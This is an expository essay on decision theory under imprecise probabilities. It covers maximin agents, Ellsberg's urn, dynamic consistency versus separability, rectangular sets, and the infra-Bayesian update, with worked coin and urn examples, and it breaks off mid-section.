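# Dynamic consistency and reflective stability of infra-Bayesian and updateless worst-case agents

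## What is a worst-case agent, and what would it mean for it to endorse its future self?

A worst-case agent represents its uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and chooses the option whose lowest expected value over that set is highest. The standard model in economics and artificial intelligence is a precise agent, which holds a single distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximizes expected utility. Abraham Wald proposed a worst-case rule for statistics in 1950. Economists later used the idea to describe how people bet when they do not know the odds, and since 2020 a few AI alignment researchers have been developing it into a theory of learning agents.

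The worst-case rule is simple to apply to a single choice, but an agent that follows it over time can make a plan, learn something, and then prefer to break the plan. An agent that foresees this has a reason to restrict its later choices or to rewrite its decision procedure.

### The rule, and a bet in numbers

Philosophers call the agent's set of distributions a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the picture of a committee, each member of which holds one distribution. Let C be the set, and let f be an option that pays f(ω), measured in utility, if the world is in state ω. Then

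lower expectation of f = minimum over p in C of Σ p(ω) f(ω),

and the maximin rule tells the agent to take the option for which this number is largest. Authors usually assume that C is closed and convex, which means among other things that it contains every mixture of its members. The assumption does no harm here, since the expected value under a mixture lies between the values under its ingredients and so never pushes the minimum down.

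The standard illustration goes back to Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent's set therefore contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3, blue some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b. Four bets each pay 1 if they win and 0 if they lose.

| Bet | Wins on | Expected value | Lower expectation |
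|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | b | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A worst-case agent prefers I to II and IV to III. An agent with precise beliefs can't have both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue, while the second requires blue or yellow to be more probable than red or yellow, and hence blue to be more probable than red. Many experimental subjects choose as the worst-case agent does, although some experiments find the pattern rarer than textbooks suggest. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a deflationary reading, in which these choices come from a habit of suspicion, since people who offer bets often have an advantage. That habit would produce the same choices in someone with precise beliefs. The urn example therefore illustrates the rule well enough, but it doesn't prove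 that the rule is rational.

The urn also shows that the agent violates independence, the axiom of standard decision theory that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Its preferences are still complete (it can compare any two options) and transitive (they never run in a circle), because it assigns each option a single number. The agent prefers bet I, on red, to bet II, on blue, because their lower expectations are 1/3 and 0. Mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow reverses this preference. Half a stake on red and half on yellow has a lower expectation of 1/6, because there may be no yellow marbles. Half a stake on blue and half on yellow is worth 1/3 whatever the proportion of blue to yellow, because the yellow bet makes up for any shortage of blue marbles.

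Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, weakened the independence axiom to allow this sort of hedging. They kept completeness, transitivity, and the usual continuity and monotonicity conditions, but required independence only for mixtures with a constant option, which gives the same result in every state and so cannot serve as a hedge. They added uncertainty aversion, which says that if the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. They proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it maximizes its minimum expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent among all options, the set is unique, so an observer could in principle infer it from the agent's choices.

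The worst-case agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent. Another common way to use a credal set gives up completeness. On that approach the agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in the set, so many pairs of options stay unranked. Adding a small bonus to one option shows how an unranked pair differs from indifference. For the worst-case agent, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow tie at 0. If the yellow bet also pays a penny whatever marble comes out, the agent strictly prefers it. Under the unanimity rule the two bets stay unranked, because the bet on blue is still better under some distributions. Since the worst-case agent's preferences have no such gaps, an argument against it has to appeal to independence or to its conduct over time.

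### Why hold a set at all

One motive is that the evidence often fails to single out a prior. A precise agent will plausibly assign probability 1/2 to heads both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A credal set can represent the difference. For a coin that the agent knows to be fair, it contains only the value 1/2, while for the unknown coin it may contain every value from 0 to 1. Defenders of precision reply that the difference appears in how the agent learns, since another toss would barely change the first estimate but would change the second considerably. That is correct, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not justify preferring a bet on the fair coin. An expected-utility maximizer with probability 1/2 for both must value the two bets equally.

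The other motive comes from machine learning theory, and what follows relies on it more. If a Bayesian learner's prior gives the true environment positive probability, however small, its predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth, at least about the events that its own behaviour lets it see. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, this guarantee no longer holds.

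*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first post in Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, shows how a Bayesian learner can fail. Suppose a learner assumes that it is seeing independent tosses of one coin with an unknown bias, all biases being equally likely. After s heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If the tosses in fact alternate strictly, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is wrong about the mechanism but tolerable. Now suppose the tosses come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails. At the end of each long run, the learner gives about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop, and it stays wrong for longer each time, so it never reaches a good approximation.

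Real environments are almost certainly non-realizable, because an agent cannot work with a hypothesis more complex than itself, and the world contains the agent and other agents that may be more complex still. This limit also affects self-endorsement, since an agent that considers rewriting itself needs a model of itself, and that model cannot be perfect. A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule it could never feasibly compute by asking one well-chosen question. A reply granted this but called such cases contrived, and said it remains very implausible that someone could write down a class of hypotheses that a machine could learn and that contained an exact description of the universe.

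A set of distributions can express a known regularity and leave the rest open. For the hypothesis that every second bit in an endless string is 0, the set contains all distributions on which that holds. The remaining bits may follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, the originator of infra-Bayesianism, explained why an agent shouldn't simply average over the set and stay Bayesian. Any average is again a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the remaining bits too, and in a sufficiently complex world those predictions will be bad. The worst-case agent relies only on the guarantee that the known regularity supports.

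Gelb's post turns the same idea into a bet. Omega, an imaginary agent that predicts very well, chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each answer is yes with probability 1/2, and a correct bet wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a precise agent who assumes the choice of question is unrelated to his answers, expects an average gain of five cents and bets. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right on both questions, so 3/4 of the time Omega can choose one he got wrong, and his true expectation is 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents. Ingrid holds a set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Each bet has a negative lower expectation and refusing has 0, so she refuses. I think many readers would object that a precise agent who gave enough weight to hostile selection would refuse too. That objection is fair, and it makes the example less damaging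 to precision than it looks. Ingrid's advantage is that she did not have to guess how Omega chooses.

### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

An agent that learns as it goes can wait for an observation and then choose an action, or it can choose a policy in advance, a complete plan that gives an action for every observation it might make. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which these two methods can lead to different choices. A bag holds 200 numbered cards, 100 odd and 100 even. Each hundred contains 33 red cards and 67 that are blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion that is the same for both hundreds. A subject names a winning colour for odd cards and one for even cards, which makes nine possible policies. The experimenters then announce whether the winning card is odd or even,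 and the subject chooses a colour again.

Betting on red in both cases wins with 66 cards out of 200. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins with 67, whatever the proportion of blue to yellow, because each blue card missing from the odd half means an extra yellow card in the even half. A worst-case agent that ranks policies therefore picks a hedge of this kind. Infra-Bayesians describe the ranking as a game against Murphy, an imagined adversary who sees the whole policy and then picks the worst member of the set. Murphy cannot reduce the hedge's 67 winning cards. Once the agent learns that the card is odd, however, the bet on yellow no longer applies. Blue now guarantees only 1 card in 100 and red guarantees 33, so an agent that chooses again using only the updated set will switch to red.

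Whether this switch is a fault depends on the standard applied. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's choices after any observation to be the ones its best earlier plan prescribed, and the agent that switches to red fails it. The same agent satisfies separability, which requires a later choice to depend only on what can still happen. (Economists call this consequentialism, a word that moral philosophers use for something else.) An agent that stays with blue because yellow would have covered it if the card had been even is dynamically consistent but violates separability. Among the 157 subjects whom Bleichrodt and colleagues tested, about a third were averse to unknown odds, and most of those satisfied separability but not dynamic consistency. This evidence about people doesn't settle what a designer should want from a machine.

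An agent is reflectively stable if, when able to rewrite its own decision procedure, it sees no gain in doing so. An agent can carry out all its plans and still not be reflectively stable. For example, Omega might punish any agent that runs a particular algorithm, however the agent behaves. Kosoy mentions this kind of case on AXRP when discussing which decision problems are fair. A precise agent running that algorithm may carry out all its plans and ignore everything that can no longer happen, but it would still gain by becoming a different agent in time to avoid the punishment. An agent can also be reflectively stable without being able to keep its plans. If it wrongly expects to keep them, it sees nothing to gain from a rewrite until it breaks one.

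In practice the properties are connected, because an agent that correctly foresees its own reversals can gain by preventing them. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* argues that dynamically inconsistent AI systems therefore have an incentive to modify themselves, and that such modification is risky. Safety properties that the designers established for the original procedure may not carry over to its replacement.

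### Two designs

Infra-Bayesian agents still update on observations, but they update something other than a plain set of probability distributions. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor. Their 2020 post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* makes a dynamically consistent update its first requirement. They found that a set of distributions carries too little information for this, so they attached to each distribution a constant that records the expected utility from the course of events an observation has ruled out.

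Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, as a design for an AI that never conditions its beliefs on what it observes and instead chooses the output that is best according to its original beliefs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes a later version, in which the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best one, and afterwards only looks up what it prescribes. Dai's agent had a single probability distribution, whereas a worst-case version ranks the mappings by lower expectation.

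Both designs are meant to produce an agent that stays with blue when the card turns out to be odd. The question is whether either kind of agent can keep its set of distributions permanently, with no reason to rewrite itself or settle on a single prior, and what it must give up to do so.

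## Why does updating every distribution in the set make the agent abandon its plan?

An agent that holds a single distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans. Member-by-member updating applies the same rule to every distribution in a set and keeps all the results. An agent that updates this way can abandon its plan because it takes the minimum over its set once when it plans and again after it updates, and the two minima can come from different distributions.

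### The coin example

Diffractor and Vanessa imagine an agent that sees how a fair coin landed and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent's set contains two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and the agent assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it says how the coin landed, and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever it says. If the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has four deterministic policies.

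| Says on heads | Says on tails | Expected payoff in COPY | Expected payoff in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Saying "tails" on tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to decide what to say on heads. Always saying "tails" guarantees an average of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25.

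An agent that can randomize does better. Suppose it says "heads" on heads with probability q and always says "tails" on tails. Its expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5q in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5q in REVERSE HEADS. The smaller of the two is largest at q = 0.25, where both equal 0.625, so that is the agent's best guarantee. This assumes that Murphy knows q when choosing the environment but doesn't know how the agent's randomization will come out. If Murphy knew that too, the best guarantee would fall to 0.5. Diffractor and Vanessa leave randomization out for a related reason. It requires a source of random bits that the rest of the environment cannot read, and an agent may not have one.

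Suppose the coin shows heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so after member-by-member updating the agent is as unsure between them as before. Saying "heads" pays 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" pays 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both options have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent is indifferent and may well say "heads", which cuts the guarantee of its whole policy from 0.5 to 0.25. A small change to the payoffs makes the agent strictly prefer to abandon its plan. If REVERSE HEADS paid 0.1 instead of 0 for "heads" on heads, always saying "tails" would still be the best plan without randomization, with a guarantee of 0.5 against 0.3 for matching the coin. But on seeing heads, the agent would say "heads", which guarantees 0.1, rather than "tails", which guarantees 0.

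With the original payoffs, an agent that can randomize also breaks its plan. On heads, the lower expectation of its planned mixture (q = 0.25) is now 0.25, because COPY gives a payoff only when the agent says "heads". An even mixture has a lower expectation of 0.5, so the agent switches to it. Over the whole problem, even mixing earns 0.75 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5, while the plan guarantees 0.625. An agent that foresees the switch would therefore give up as much as 0.125 in every outcome for a device that holds it to the plan.

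The agent switches because member-by-member updating leaves the reward on tails out of its calculation. When the agent compares policies in advance, Murphy has to choose one environment for both faces of the coin. An agent that says "tails" on tails earns 1 there in COPY, but 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. The higher reward on tails in COPY makes up for doing worse on heads in that environment, so the best plan leans towards saying "tails" on heads, which protects the agent in REVERSE HEADS. After the update, Murphy can choose an environment for heads alone, even if he would have chosen a different one for tails.

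A general inequality describes this. For a fixed policy, write V(p, E) for its expected payoff under distribution p once the agent has observed E. Then

min over p of Σ p(E) V(p, E) ≥ min over p of Σ p(E) [min over p′ of V(p′, E)],

where the sums run over the possible observations. The left side is the policy's lower expectation in advance. On the right, Murphy chooses again after every observation. For the plan with q = 0.25, the left side is 0.625 and the right side 0.375. When the two sides differ, the agent can come to see a good plan as a poor one merely because it has learned something.

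Updating each distribution separately also discards information about how well each one predicted the observation. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which one distribution assigned the observation probability 0.5 and another 0.01. The agent updates both and then treats them equally, although the first gave the observation fifty times as much probability. One remedy is to drop the distributions that predicted badly. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only those that gave the observation the highest probability. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a milder rule, under which the agent keeps every distribution whose probability for the observation is at least some fraction of the highest one. This does not secure dynamic consistency, as Kovach acknowledges, although it seems a sensible way to learn. It also can't help with the coin, because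 COPY and REVERSE HEADS gave heads the same probability, so the agent would keep both under any such rule.

### Paying not to know

The same weakness can lead an agent to turn down free information. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin has landed heads, and it can trade the ticket for a sure 0.4. Someone has drawn a ball from an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportions, and offers to tell the agent whether the two results match (heads with blue, or tails with green).

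Without the report, the ticket has a lower expectation of 0.5 and the agent keeps it. If the agent learns that the results match, the coin landed heads exactly when the ball is blue, so the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If it learns that they don't match, the coin landed heads exactly when the ball is green, and the probability of heads is just as uncertain. Either report lowers the ticket's lower expectation to 0, so the agent trades it for 0.4. The agent would have done better without the report, and beforehand it would pay up to 0.1 to stop it.

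Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, use the same coin and urn, except that their ticket pays on a match and the agent may learn how the coin landed. They object that under member-by-member updating all news can be bad news. Statisticians call the effect dilation. Wheeler (2021), in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, defines it as a widening of an event's range of probabilities no matter how some question is answered.

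A precise agent has no reason to pay to avoid the report in a problem like this. It can always act as it would have without the report, and it does something else only when it expects to gain. The worst-case agent could also ignore the report and keep its ticket, but only if something commits it to that policy. Its aversion to information therefore comes from its inability to keep a plan.

Wheeler finds dilation less paradoxical than it looks. The set contains some distributions on which heads and a match tend to occur together (those with mostly blue balls) and others on which they tend not to. The report is therefore relevant to the coin, but the agent doesn't know in which direction. Wheeler also notes that information can do harm in games, as when a used-car dealer loses business because customers know that he knows more than they do. The comparison suits a worst-case agent, which evaluates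 its options as if it were playing against Murphy. Wheeler would keep the updating rule and choose another decision rule, because under some decision rules for sets of probabilities, free information never leaves the agent worse off in expectation. This may be good advice, but an agent that followed it would no longer be a worst-case agent.

### The conflict between consistency and separability

Ellsberg's urn shows that no updating rule can solve the problem while keeping separability. The worst-case agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefers a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, add a stage at which the agent learns that the marble is not yellow.

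The bets on red and on blue both lose if the marble is yellow, so they differ only when it isn't. Dynamic consistency therefore requires the agent to keep preferring red once yellow is excluded. The bets on "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow" both win if the marble is yellow, so by the same reasoning the agent must keep preferring "blue or yellow". But with yellow excluded, "red or yellow" wins exactly when red does, and "blue or yellow" wins exactly when blue does. Separability then requires the agent to rank the second pair the same way as the first, which contradicts the preferences that dynamic consistency requires.

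The argument generalizes. If two options pay the same whenever an event E does not occur, dynamic consistency makes the agent's present ranking of them agree with its ranking after it learns E. Suppose their common payoff outside E is replaced by another common payoff. By separability, the later ranking does not change, since nothing inside E has changed, so by dynamic consistency the present ranking does not change either. If this holds for every event, the agent's preferences obey the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made an axiom of his 1954 theory of expected utility. The principle states that a payoff two options share cannot affect their order, and worst-case agents violate it whenever they hedge.

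Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved that the two requirements, together with some weak further axioms, yield expected utility maximization and Bayesian updating. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, had replaced the sure-thing principle in Savage's axioms with dynamic consistency. They concluded that the agent must hold a single probability distribution and update it by Bayes' rule. Their conclusion is slightly weaker than Ghirardato's, since an agent can rank options by one distribution without maximizing expected utility.

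These theorems rest on several assumptions that matter here, including that the agent's preferences are complete. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) explains that an agent can update every distribution in its set and satisfy both requirements if it prefers one option to another only when all the distributions agree. Reversals appear when such an agent completes its preferences by using the worst-case rule wherever its distributions disagree.

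Gul and Pesendorfer drop another assumption, that the agent doesn't care in what order it learns things. Their updating rule satisfies separability and doesn't make the agent want to commit in advance, but the agent may prefer to have the ball drawn before the coin lands, even if it makes no decision in between. Weakening dynamic consistency itself seems to achieve less. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* proposes a weaker version that does not imply the full sure-thing principle. The models it allows still don't produce the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, unless the agent can only receive information that makes its set less imprecise, such as news about the proportion of the two unknown colours.

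The requirement that the argument hold for every event is also a real restriction, and one of the ways out relies on relaxing it.

### What the agent can give up

The agent can use a single distribution instead of a set. Bastianello and colleagues, who think of the set as a panel of experts, describe this as picking one expert and ignoring the rest. They object that there seems to be no objective way to find the best one. The agent can also lose its guarantee this way. If it gives COPY and REVERSE HEADS a probability of 1/2 each, it expects 0.5 from either answer on heads, so it may match the coin, which guarantees only 0.25.

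The agent can also keep its set, accept that it will change its mind, and plan around that. Economists call this sophisticated choice or consistent planning. Siniscalchi (2011) gives axioms for such an agent, which updates member by member, applies the worst-case rule at every decision, and treats the behaviour of its future selves as a constraint. In the coin example, the agent knows that it will randomize evenly on heads, so it doesn't count on the 0.625 it could get with a binding plan, and it gets 0.5. In the ticket example, it foresees that it would trade the ticket away after hearing the report, so it declines to hear it. It does better than a naive agent in that its reversals never surprise it. But in the coin example it would still give up as much as 0.125 to bind itself, and it could do so without outside help if it were able to rewrite its own decision procedure. Sophisticated choice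 therefore leaves the motive for self-modification intact, and arguably strengthens it, because the agent now knows exactly how much it will lose by changing its mind.

### Enlarging the set until it is rectangular

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep the worst-case rule, separability and dynamic consistency all at once. They do it by fixing in advance what the agent can learn and when, and by restricting its set. Suppose the agent will learn whether F is true. Take three members of the set, m, p and p′, which may all be different, and form the mixture

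m(F) · p(· | F) + m(not F) · p′(· | not F).

This distribution uses m for the next step, p for what follows if F is true, and p′ for what follows if F is false. The set is rectangular if it contains every such mixture at every stage where the agent learns something. Epstein and Schneider prove that agents whose preferences satisfy the worst-case axioms at every stage are dynamically consistent exactly when their set is rectangular and they update it member by member. With a rectangular set, Murphy gains nothing from a second choice, because the original set already contains any combination that choice could produce, so the two sides of the inequality above are equal.

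The pair of environments in the coin example is not rectangular. To make it rectangular, we have to add two hybrids, one that behaves like COPY on heads and REVERSE HEADS on tails, and one that behaves like REVERSE HEADS on heads and COPY on tails. For an agent that always says "tails" on tails, the guarantees change as follows.

| Probability of saying "heads" on heads | Guarantee with the original pair | Guarantee with the rectangular set |
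|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.25 without randomization, and from 0.625 to 0.5 with it. The enlarged agent randomizes evenly on heads, just as the plan-breaking agent did, so the enlargement hasn't improved its behaviour. It has only changed how the agent rates the better plan, which now appears to guarantee 0.375, so the agent no longer wants to bind itself to that plan.

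Whether that is a loss depends on whether the hybrids are real possibilities. If unrelated mechanisms might govern the two faces of the coin, the hybrids belonged in the set from the start, and the original guarantee of 0.625 was never sound. If the agent has good evidence that one mechanism governs both, enlarging the set discards that evidence. The same happens with Ellsberg's urn when the agent will learn whether the marble is yellow. In the original set, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". A rectangular set must contain every combination of the two, so the probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the marbles are red. The agent then prefers "red or yellow", with a lower expectation of 1/3, to "blue or yellow", with a lower expectation of 0, so the set no longer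 produces the pattern of choices it was meant to explain.

*Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* argues that, in general, a dynamically consistent agent may have to adopt distributions outside the information it was given. Bastianello and colleagues accept this and regard the added distributions as further experts with a veto, whom a cautious decision maker should be willing to hear. Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but reply that a theory without it leaves behaviour unexplained until someone specifies how the conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves is resolved.

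I think the fixed schedule of learning is the more serious difficulty for an agent that acts in the world. A set that is rectangular for one sequence of observations usually isn't for another. Gul and Pesendorfer complain that this makes the theory useless for problems in which people choose or influence what they learn, and a machine that runs its own experiments constantly faces such problems. It could try to make its set rectangular for every event it might learn, but then the theorems of Ghirardato and of Epstein and Le Breton apply again, and under their conditions the agent must use a single distribution.

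### Giving up separability

The remaining option is to let a later choice depend on what can no longer happen. Asano and Kojima name Mark Machina, and Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, as economists who took this approach. The agent can then keep its original pair of environments, its worst-case rule and its guarantee of 0.625. On heads it says "heads" with probability 0.25, as planned, because it considers what it would have earned on tails. Infra-Bayesian and updateless agents both work this way.

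If the agent were bound by mistake to say "heads" on tails, it would have earned nothing on tails in COPY, and its best reply on heads would be to say "heads" with probability 0.75 instead of 0.25. An agent bound in this way and one that isn't can therefore see the same coin, face the same payoffs from then on, and both be right, by this standard, to behave differently. Many decision theorists regard this difference as irrational.

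## How does the infra-Bayesian update keep later choices in line with the plan?

When the coin lands heads, the infra-Bayesian update records what the agent would have earned on tails as a number attached to each distribution in the agent's set. The agent can then forget everything else about the tails branch and still rank its remaining options as it would have in advance.

### What a set of probability distributions leaves out

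To condition a distribution on an event E, the agent deletes the probability of every state outside E, then divides what remains by p(E) so that the total is 1 again. Diffractor and Vanessa treat these steps separately and call the first the raw update. For a single distribution, the division doesn't change how the options rank, because it multiplies the value of every option by the same number. In a set, each distribution has its own p(E), so the division changes how their values compare, and the minimum depends on that comparison.

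In the earlier example, two distributions assigned probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 to an observation. If the agent skips the division, it is left with two measures whose totals are 0.5 and 0.01. A measure is like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1. A guaranteed utility of 1 after the observation adds 0.5 to the expected utility of the whole plan under the first distribution, but only 0.01 under the second.

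Besides the totals, the agent has to keep the off-branch value, which is the expected utility that each distribution assigned to the course of events the observation has ruled out. If the agent looked only at the totals, Murphy would nearly always pick the distribution that gave the observation a low probability, since everything after the observation counts for so little there. Whether that is the right worst case depends on what the agent gets if the observation doesn't occur. If it gets nothing, a distribution that makes the observation rare is bad for it. If it gets 1, the plan is worth at least 0.99 under that distribution, and Murphy can usually do more harm with the other one.

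### Pairs of a measure and a constant

An infra-Bayesian agent works with pairs (m, b), called a-measures. The measure m gives each state a weight of 0 or more, and the constant b is an amount of utility, also 0 or more. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the value of an option f under the pair is

m(f) + b = Σ m(ω) f(ω) + b.

The agent ranks each option by its lowest value over all the pairs in its set, or by the infimum if there is no lowest value. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every measure has total mass 1 and every constant is 0.

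Two different sets of pairs can match in the lowest value they give each option. For example, if a set contains some measure with a constant of 0.2, adding the same measure with a constant of 0.3 makes no difference, because Murphy would never choose the pair with the higher constant. The theory removes this redundancy by adding every pair that can't lower any option's value, so that sets that give the same lowest values become identical.

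Some of the added pairs have measures that are negative in places. Suppose we take a pair from the set, subtract 0.1 from the weight of one state, and add 0.1 to the constant. No option pays more than 1 in that state, so each option loses at most 0.1 from the first change and gains 0.1 from the second. Adding the new pair to the set therefore can't lower any option's worst-case value, even if the state's weight is now below 0. Pairs in this wider class are called sa-measures. Diffractor and Vanessa compare the negative weights to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in the final results.

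An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of these pairs that contains all such additions and meets a few further conditions. The pairs that Murphy might need must have no negative weights, and a small change in an option must change its value only slightly. An option that yields 0 in every state must have value 0, and one that yields 1 in every state must have value 1. These last two conditions replace the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

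We can also describe an infradistribution by the function that gives each option its lowest value. For a probability distribution this function is linear, so a half-and-half mixture of two options is worth the average of the two. But the function for an infradistribution only has to be concave, so the mixture may be worth more than the average. This gain from hedging is why the worst-case agent in Ellsberg's urn violated independence.

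### The update, applied to the coin

Suppose the agent learns that E is true. Let f be what an option pays in the states inside E, and let g be what the agent would have received in the states outside it. The raw update replaces each pair (m, b) by

(m restricted to E, b + Σ m(ω) g(ω) over the states ω outside E).

The measure loses its weight outside E, and the constant gains the expected utility that this weight would have supplied.

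In the coin example, let each state specify both how the coin landed and which environment the agent is in. COPY and REVERSE HEADS are then two distributions over states, each with a constant of 0. The agent plans to say "tails" on tails, which earns 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Tails has probability 1/2 in both environments, so when the coin shows heads, the constants become 0.5 and 0.25.

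The second step restores the normal scale. Write W(f, g) for the lower expectation, before the observation, of a plan that pays f inside E and g outside it. W(0, g) is then what the plan would guarantee if everything inside E paid 0, and W(1, g) what it would guarantee if everything inside E paid 1. The agent subtracts W(0, g) from every constant, and then divides all the measures and constants by W(1, g) − W(0, g). The updated value of f is

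[W(f, g) − W(0, g)] / [W(1, g) − W(0, g)].

In the coin example, REVERSE HEADS sets both W(0, g), which is 0.25, and W(1, g), which is 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 from each constant, then dividing the constants and measures by 0.5, turns the constants into 0.5 and 0 and gives each measure a total of 1.

| After heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw constant | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
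| Raw value of saying "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Raw value of saying "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rescaled constant | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Rescaled value of saying "tails" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled value of saying "heads" | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. Under member-by-member updating, both answers had a lower expectation of 0. The infra-Bayesian update adds 0.5 to the value in COPY, which raises the lower expectation of "tails" to 0.5. The lower expectation of "heads" is still 0 because of REVERSE HEADS. An agent that can randomize also sticks to its plan. If it says "heads" with probability q, its value is q + 0.5 in COPY and 1 − q in REVERSE HEADS. The smaller of these is largest at q = 0.25, which is the mixture it chose in advance.

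An observation doesn't have to rule out any states. Suppose the agent sees the coin in poor light and reads it correctly 90 percent of the time. It multiplies the weight of each state by the chance that the state would have produced the reading it got, and the remaining weight goes into the constant. If the agent reads "heads" and would have said "tails" after reading "tails", the raw constants are 0.45 in COPY and 0.275 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5 over the whole problem, while saying "heads" guarantees only 0.3.

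### Why the ranking stays the same

The update is dynamically consistent because it preserves the ranking of options. Under any one pair, the value of the whole plan is the sum of what f contributes inside E, what g contributes outside E, and the pair's existing constant. The raw update moves g's contribution into the constant, so the total stays the same. Since this holds for every pair, Murphy's minimum stays the same too. The rescaling then subtracts the same amount from every option's value and divides by the same positive number.

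Rearranging the formula shows this directly. If S stands for W(1, g) − W(0, g), then

W(f, g) = W(0, g) + S × (updated value of f).

Neither W(0, g) nor S depends on f. S can't be negative, because a plan that yields 1 throughout E is never worse than one that yields 0 there. If S is positive, the agent ranks its options after the update exactly as it ranked the whole plans containing them beforehand, including any ties. In the coin example, the identity gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for always saying "tails" and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 for matching the coin, which are the guarantees the agent calculated at the start. For the randomized plan, it gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625.

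The update reduces to Bayes' rule when the agent's set contains a single distribution p. The contribution of g is then the same in W(f, g) and W(0, g), so it cancels, leaving the sum of p(ω) f(ω) over the states in E, divided by p(E). This is the ordinary conditional expectation. Such an agent can therefore ignore the other branch without breaking its plan. If the set contains several distributions, Murphy may pick different ones for W(f, g) and W(0, g), and then g doesn't cancel.

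The infra-Bayesian update and member-by-member updating sometimes agree. If REVERSE HEADS paid 1 on tails instead of 0.5, both environments would have the same constant after heads, and the agent would be indifferent between the two answers. This indifference would be correct, because always saying "tails" and matching the coin would then both guarantee 0.5.

If the agent learns one thing and later another, it ends up with the same infradistribution as if it had learned both at once, provided that the constants count what it would have received in every state that either update ruled out. It can carry the constants forward instead of keeping a record of each abandoned branch.

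When the agent's actions influence what it observes, Diffractor and Vanessa replace the set with a function that assigns a set of pairs to each policy. They found that a plain set of environments contains redundant information, because adding an environment to it can make no detectable difference under any policy. When such an agent updates, it has to specify what its policy does everywhere outside the observed history. It also has to use the same two numbers to rescale the sets for all the policies it is comparing, because otherwise their values would not be comparable. The same consistency result holds under these conditions.

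### Stakes in place of probabilities

Ellsberg's urn shows how the infra-Bayesian update gives up separability. Let x be the unknown probability of blue, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Suppose the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow.

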